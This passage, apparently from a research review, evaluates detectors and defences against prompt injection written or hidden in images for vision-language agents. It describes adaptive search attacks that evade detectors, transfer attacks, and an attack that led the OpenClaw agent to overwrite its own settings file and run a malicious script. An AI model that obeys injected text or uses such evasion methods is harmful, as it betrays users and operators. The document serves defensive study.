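The fully tuned Phi-3.5 version caught every attack but flagged 11% of harmless images, because its settings make an alarm easy to trigger. It uses 11 neighbours at each of 8 layers, or 88 in all, and with a threshold of 0.06, about five malicious neighbours are enough for an alarm. The threshold-only version uses 11 neighbours at each of 24 layers, or 264 in all, and its threshold of 0.68 requires about 180 of them to be malicious. It missed 16 attacks and raised no false alarms.

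Azov and colleagues set both thresholds by the same rule, which allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of a separate set of 1,000 harmless images. On the test images, one version raised no false alarms, but the fully tuned version exceeded the intended rate a hundredfold. The fully tuned version had looked at least as good before the test, so an operator would have had no reason to avoid it.

Gemma 3's fully tuned version caught 71% of the attacks overall, but its results varied sharply by source. It caught 99% of those from VPI-Bench, a collection of attacks on agents that use computers, but missed all 140 from ASTRA. Azov and colleagues made the ASTRA images themselves by typesetting malicious prompts on a plain background, in a layout that appears nowhere in the stored examples. Phi-3.5 caught all 140.

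Gemma 3 apparently contained the information too. When Azov and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions instead of using only the last one, the detector missed only 24% of the ASTRA images. Still, an attacker who found a style of text that the deployed detector overlooks could keep using it, and recall against that attacker would be zero, whatever the detector's average recall.

### What SALLIE's test leaves open

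The harmless test images come from question-answering collections. Nearly half of the attack images, however, come from VPI-Bench, whose attacks appear in web pages and applications, and the ASTRA images are pictures of text. A detector that flagged anything resembling a page of text might therefore have done well. The stored examples include harmless screenshots, which should discourage this, but the test does not show how often SALLIE flags a harmless web page.

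The text that accompanies the images may also reveal which ones are attacks. The ASTRA images, for example, came with system instructions and descriptions of tools. Azov and colleagues ran several older detectors that read only this text. One of them, EEG-Defender, caught about 94% of the image attacks and flagged 53% of the harmless images. That many false alarms would make it useless in practice, but its performance is well above chance. SALLIE reads the last position, which reflects the accompanying text as well as the picture, so part of its success could also come from the text. Kale and Vishwanath found a similar problem with probes for injected text, which had partly learned the structure of the conversation.

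SALLIE's labels record whether an input contains an attack, not whether the model would obey it. Gupta and Tembey's October 2026 study suggests that this difference matters. Their probe, trained on labels of this kind, was better at recognising injections that failed, while their attention measure was better at recognising those that worked. Some internal signals can therefore track the presence of an attack, and others its success. If SALLIE behaves like the probe, its recall on attacks that work would be lower than its overall recall. Azov and colleagues do not report these two figures separately.

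They also report no attack designed to evade SALLIE. An attacker would need the last activation vector to lie near those of harmless examples in enough layers, which is a version of the feature matching that Sabour and colleagues introduced. This would be fairly hard with Phi-3.5's fully tuned settings, because five malicious neighbours are enough to reveal the attack. The threshold-only settings raise fewer false alarms but would be easier to evade, because the attacker could leave well over half of the neighbours malicious.

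### Reading the words

SnapGuard avoids the model's features altogether. Its visual test measures how unevenly brightness changes across the screenshot:

φ(x) = variance of ‖∇x‖ over all pixels

where ∇x is the brightness gradient at a pixel. This φ is unrelated to the one in the gated defence. A busy page has sharp edges in some places and smooth areas in others, so its variance is high, and two harmless examples scored about 17,000. SnapGuard flags anything below 4,450, because Du and colleagues expect malicious content to make a page smoother.

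The text test runs a text-recognition program on the original screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which brings out pale writing on a white background. It then searches the words for four kinds of phrase: prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions. The test is right to look for instructions to the reader, but ordinary pages also contain prompts to click and sign in. Without the visual test, the phrase search still flagged about 5% of harmless images.

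The full detector flagged 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of harmless pictures containing text. It caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight types. Du and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, which they asked to judge each image.

| Type of attack | SnapGuard caught | GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five types that use written instructions | 70% to 82% | 80% to 93% |
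| Three types that use perturbations | 13%, 53% and 75% | 0%, 0% and 4% |

GPT-4o flagged almost no harmless images and did at least as well as SnapGuard on every type of written attack. SnapGuard's average is higher only because of its results on the perturbations. A model that interprets the text on the page seems better at detecting written instructions. But GPT-4o is slower, taking 14.5 seconds per image compared with SnapGuard's 1.8.

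Detection also depends on how good the judge is. When Du and colleagues replaced the list of phrases with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, average recall fell from 66% to 37% and the false positive rate doubled to 18%. In the SALLIE experiments, GPT-4.1 mini caught about 74% of the image attacks with one false alarm in 460, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed three quarters of the visual prompt injections.

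Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard's robustness by adding random noise and changing the text-recognition software, and neither had much effect unless the new software read text poorly. But when Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard against an attacker who adapted by rewriting the text, about four in five attacks succeeded.

### Text in the street

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies written attacks on smart glasses, which send what the wearer sees to a vision-language model. In one scenario, a sign near a staircase tells the model to describe the way ahead as flat, and a visually impaired wearer asks whether it is safe to keep walking. The attacker does not know the question in advance but can guess what people ask there. Across 12 models, these attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulation and up to 60% in real settings.

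Li and colleagues propose two defences and report that both reduce the attacks' success while leaving the models useful for their original tasks. The first uses a text-recognition program to find text in the image, scores how suspicious it is, and masks the most suspicious regions before the model receives the image. The second works inside the vision encoder, where it detects image tokens whose features have drifted abnormally because of injected text and weakens their signal.

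Unlike switching off text heads, the token-drift defence acts on particular parts of the image, so it can leave other writing readable. It also suits its setting, because most image tokens in a view of a street or a staircase show no text, and a sign with a long sentence on it stands out. On a web page, text covers much of the image and drift caused by text is normal. The gated defence would face the same difficulty. The threat model gives the attacker no access to the model's parameters, so it excludes someone who computes gradients through the detector to keep the drift small.

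### False alarms over a hundred screenshots

The earlier calculation for a 50-screenshot task extends to longer ones. If r is the false positive rate and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless task with 100 screenshots is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^100

If the detector wrongly flags 2% of screenshots from harmless tasks, the chance that all 100 screenshots in such a task pass is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so about 87% of these tasks would trigger an alarm.

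| False positive rate | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 14% (SnapGuard on screenshots) | Practically all |
| 2% (the target for SAEgis) | 87% |
| 0.8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Even SALLIE's best result, no false alarms in 460 images, does not guarantee a usable false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 0.8%, by Azov and colleagues' 95% confidence bound. At that rate, more than half of harmless tasks would trigger an alarm. By the same method, an operator would need about 3,700 harmless screenshots without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and ten times as many to show that it is below 0.01%. None of the image-detector tests in this section used that many harmless images.

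False alarms are unlikely to be independent. SALLIE's fully tuned Phi-3.5 version flagged 37% of the harmless images from one collection but only 5% of those from another. Similarly, a banner that triggers a detector will probably do so on every page of a website. If all 100 screenshots in a task always passed or failed together, a 2% false-alarm rate would affect only 2% of tasks, compared with 87% if the alarms were independent. The true figure lies between the two. But clustering also means that a person who works mainly on the affected website would get alarms in almost every task, and would have good reason to switch the detector off.

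An operator could use a fast detector first and send only the flagged screenshots to a slower model that reads them. By Du and colleagues' figures, SnapGuard would send 14% of harmless screenshots to GPT-4o, which would add an average of about 2 seconds per harmless screenshot instead of 14.5. Most of the false alarms should disappear, since GPT-4o raised almost none. However, the system would catch an attack only if both detectors flagged it. For written instructions, recall could be no higher than SnapGuard's 70% to 82%, and GPT-4o would let through nearly all of the perturbations that SnapGuard had caught.

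## What attackers can learn about a working agent and its defences

Most of the informed attackers described so far had the model's parameters, and many also had the detector's. Someone attacking a commercial agent usually has neither, so they know much less than the attacker in Carlini and Wagner's hardest tests, who had perfect knowledge. But they can often pay for access to the same model, try an image, read the response and try again. If the agent runs on an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL, they can also download the parameters and compute gradients.

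### Attacks that use only the model's responses

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai et al., 2026) tested an attacker who controls one image and sees the model's responses, but not its parameters or token probabilities. The attacker did not use the developer's instructions or the earlier conversation, but in the main tests knew what the user would ask.

The attack adds a line of text to a picture of a document. In each round, a language model proposes 32 wordings and a judge model scores the victim's response to each. The best wording becomes the starting point for the next round. The judge distinguishes a call to the wrong tool from a call to the right tool with wrong details, so the attacker can tell when a wording is closer to succeeding. The attack stops after 50 rounds (1,600 queries).

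Each test used 100 ordinary questions about documents. The attacker tried either to make the model reveal a private fact that the developer's instructions told it to withhold, or to make it call a tool that the user had not asked for, with every detail of the call correct. In the table, "without adaptation" means that the attacker reused wordings from earlier successes without revising them for the case at hand.

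| Model | Private fact revealed | Exact tool call, without adaptation | Exact tool call, with adaptation | Median rounds to a successful tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 6% | 47% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 6% | 47% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 75% | 85% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 85% | 96% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 82% | 100% | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 51% | 85% | 3 |

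Feedback helped attackers most against the two most resistant models, where it raised their success rate from 6% to 47%. Against most of the other models, saved wordings usually worked without revision.

These rates may overstate the danger to some agents. Chen and colleagues attached every image to the user's message. They did not test images from tool calls, whose results developers train models to give less authority than the user's words, and they expect the attack to be weaker in that case. The text in the images was also visible. When they made it almost as pale as the page, the success rate fell to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but stayed at 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

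*AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied a malicious seller who can alter only the pictures in their own listings. The attack adds text to a picture and first adjusts the text's appearance, using several substitute models in place of the agent. A language model then revises the wording for up to 20 rounds, guided by a score for what the agent did. The 77 tasks covered classified adverts, a shop and a forum, and included making the agent report a wrong email address or add an item to the cart. An attack counted as successful only if it worked in all three trials.

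When the attacker could change only images, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4V, 45% on GPT-4o, 43% on GPT-4o-mini, 37% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31% on Claude 3 Opus. When the attacker could also change the text that accompanied the screenshot, the rates rose to between 52% and 75%. These rates are not comparable with those in Repeat-After-Me, because all five models are much older than the ones tested there and the tasks differ.

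Feedback seems to have mattered less on these older models. A version of the attack that never queried the agent succeeded 32% to 45% of the time, about as often as the full attack on images alone. Li and colleagues report this version alongside attacks that also changed the page's text, so the comparison may not be exact.

### Transfer to closed models

An attacker who cannot query the victim's model has to rely on transfer. Chen and colleagues tested this first with perturbations optimised on public models. One existing attack, which uses four CLIP models, never achieved either goal on any of the six models. They then built a stronger attack, which used three open vision-language models and put no limit on the size of the pixel changes, but it also never succeeded. CoTTA, an attack by Ding and colleagues, produced the exact tool call 10% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro but never on GPT-5.5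 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Written attacks transferred much better. Wordings optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a little under half the rates for direct attacks. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the same model but moved wordings to a different document and question. They succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini, about two thirds of the direct rates. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who had neither the model nor the question.

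The attacker's goal also affects transfer. When Li and colleagues tested an earlier perturbation attack on their five closed models, it succeeded 12% to 23% of the time overall. It sometimes made an agent report the wrong colour but never a chosen email address, which their own written attack achieved 65% of the time. This supports the explanation that perturbations can shift an image's general meaning more easily than they can produce exact text.

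Even on open models, an altered image may disrupt the answer without delivering the attacker's message. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Liu and Lao made universal images, each optimised to produce one chosen phrase whatever the user asks. They then used a ready-made network to convert these into changes of up to 16/255 on ordinary photographs and screenshots. Finally, they compared how four small open models answered when given the clean and altered images, using 6,615 pairs of answers.

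The answers differed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs. Only 50 answers, or 0.76%, contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. A third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, which never changed its answers, so the other three models changed theirs almost every time. Counting any changed answer as a success would have made the attack look very effective.

However, the 0.76% is little evidence of how well the best possible perturbation would work. The network that transferred the changes to new pictures was not trained on the attacker's phrases, and Liu and Lao suspect that it erased much of their detail. Aichberger and colleagues optimised their patches directly for exact commands and succeeded in controlling models whose parameters they had. Liu and Lao also tried one image on GPT-4o and it failed, but they kept no record of the session.

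Perturbations currently look less practical than written text for making a closed agent take an exact action. This matters for detectors such as SAEgis, whose published tests cover only perturbations. Attackers who target open models are best able to use perturbations, and they could also compute gradients through any detector whose parameters were public.

### Twelve text defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences that protect language models from jailbreaks or prompt injection. All the attacks were text. They used four classes of attack and chose those they expected to work best on each defence:

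- Gradient-based attacks adjust the text using the model's gradients.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores its attempts receive.
- Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human testers write and revise attacks themselves. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Six of the defences are not detectors. Three add to or rearrange the model's instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of them, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against the third 98% of the time. The other three retrain the model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time.

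The other six defences are detectors. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor classify text as safe or unsafe. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text, so MELON raises an alarm. The table shows results for these five detectors when the agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search attack had up to 800 queries per case, and the median counts only cases where it succeeded.

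| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay resistant if the operator reduced false alarms to an acceptable level.

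The sixth detector, Data Sentinel, prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Text found through reinforcement learning passed this check every time and still made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

The results also varied by model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 49% to 81% of the time with the five detectors in the table. Human testers did better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%.

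### How far these results apply to images

The results are a good guide to attacks written in images. Chen and colleagues' attack uses the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the response and revising the best attempt. A detector that extracts words from a screenshot and classifies them is vulnerable to the same rewording as a text detector.

The argument applies less directly to feature-level detectors of perturbations, since none of the 12 defences monitors a vision encoder. An attacker with the parameters probably finds images easier to attack than text, because colour values can change in small steps. Text consists of separate tokens, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on it unreliable. Without the parameters, images are probably harder to attack, because a person or language model can reword a sentence sensibly without gradients but has no comparable way to revise millions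 of colour values.

### An attack on a working agent

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to the chat service Discord. The attacker was an untrusted user in the same channel who could send the agent messages and pictures. OpenClaw's standing instructions forbid it from following commands in outside data, and its software surrounds strangers' messages with warnings.

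The researchers first built a simulated version of the agent. The attacker's goal was to make it overwrite one of its own settings files, which OpenClaw loads into its standing instructions every time it starts. A successful change would therefore persist, and the attacker's words would have the same authority as the developer's instructions. Text alone succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and never with GPT-5.5. Text combined with an optimised image succeeded in 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% with GPT-5.5.

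They then sent one of these images and a text message to a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote the file, and after a follow-up message it downloaded and ran a malicious script. They had optimised the image on the simulated agent, so they did not need feedback from the real one.

### Keeping the detector secret

A defender can keep a detector secret even if the model behind the agent is widely available. Chen and colleagues approximated this situation by taking images that an attacker had optimised against undefended models, then adding seven simple defences that the attacker had not accounted for. The table shows how often the images still produced the exact tool call.

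| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with detected attacks removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
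| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Every defence helped, but none brought attack success close to zero on all three models. In the last three rows the model still received the original image, so it could still see an attack that had been removed from the extracted text. An attacker who adapted to these defences would do at least as well. Li and colleagues report a similar benefit from a small captioning model that blocks any image in which it finds an instruction. It reduced the success of their attack on GPT-4o from 68% to 21%, but they report no adapted attack and no false positive rate.

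Keeping a defence secret helps less once the attacker can observe the defended system. MELON depends on attackers not knowing that it runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge. Without that knowledge, the attacker found by chance text that triggered the tool call only in the run with the user's real request. The human testers also did not know whether a defence was present, yet they defeated every defence.

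Data Sentinel is weaker evidence about secrecy. The attacking model had the published description of the method, and it received a score based partly on how readily the detector's model repeated the secret key. A real attacker would not normally receive that score.

These experiments did not test secret feature-level detectors for images. The closest evidence is from 2017, when most attacks built on a substitute detector also worked on the real one, but those detectors protected small networks that recognised handwritten digits. A secret sparse autoencoder inside a large model might be harder to imitate, particularly if the defender also kept its training data and feature list secret.

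### Limiting queries

A query limit could stop many of these attacks if it applied to the attacker's whole search. On Claude Opus 4.7, half of the successful tool-call attacks by Chen and colleagues needed 17 rounds or more, and 17 rounds can use 544 queries. But against text detectors, the search by Nasr and colleagues often succeeded within 50 queries, which an ordinary user could easily send in a day.

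A detector and a query limit can strengthen each other. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In one human test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. At those rates, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about 69% of the time without MELON and 4% of the time with it. With 500 attempts, the chance of success against MELON would rise to about 87%. A detector that persistent attackers eventually defeat could still be valuable if they get only a few attempts.

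This calculation is rough because testers differ in skill and learn from their failures. The rates are also noisy. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard detector than without it, which suggests that the people and effort behind the two sets of submissions differed.

The limit also counts only queries to the defended agent. In the OpenClaw attack, the trial and error happened on a simulation. An attacker can also query the same commercial model through a separate account, or spread attempts on the real agent across many accounts. A query limit is therefore most useful when the detector is also secret, because the attacker then has no complete copy of the defended agent to practise on.

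### Retraining

A defender who discovers new attacks can add them to the detector's training data, but the three retrained models in the study by Nasr and colleagues show the weakness of relying on a fixed collection. Only 2% of the attacks in a standard collection succeeded against MetaSecAlign, but 96% of the search attacks did. Nasr and colleagues argue that in image classification, only training that generates new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it generates. Such training can still fail, as it did for the small detector that Hosseini and colleagues retrained.

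Attackers can also learn from earlier successes. Chen and colleagues used theirs to build a library of 32 wordings, which raised the success of unadapted attacks from 32% to 75% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 41% to 82% on Qwen3-VL. The library hardly helped on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, where the attacker needed a fresh search. If retraining made saved wordings useless on other models as well, attackers would have to search again after each update. They would need many more queries, but a new attack could still succeed.

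### What an attacker learns from a block

When an agent openly refuses an image, the attacker learns that the detector caught it. Without that notice, a failed attack could also mean that the image passed the detector but did not control the model. Knowing which happened helps the attacker decide whether to work on evading the detector or controlling the model, much as the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues switches between fooling the classifier and evading the detector.

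After each attempt on a text classifier, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. The score showed when an attempt had come closer to passing. An operator does not need to reveal it. Nasr and colleagues explain that a search that receives only success or failure cannot measure progress and becomes essentially random. They avoided this by also giving the attacker the model's responses. But Karkar and colleagues found with the transport detector that even a yes-or-no alarm can help an attacker who knows the model.

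A defender could reveal less by returning an ordinary answer instead of a refusal. AVERT does this when it generates a repaired answer, but its adaptive tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so they did not measure whether hiding the detection helps. A silent repair also leaves the user unaware that a page is hostile. An attacker who is waiting for the agent to visit a link or send a file can still see whether the attack worked.

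An attacker who plants an image on a web page may see only that final result. The human testers in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which gave them much better feedback than the attacker would get from someone else's agent. To get similar feedback, the attacker would have to run a copy of the agent, which would include the detector only if the defender had made the detector available.
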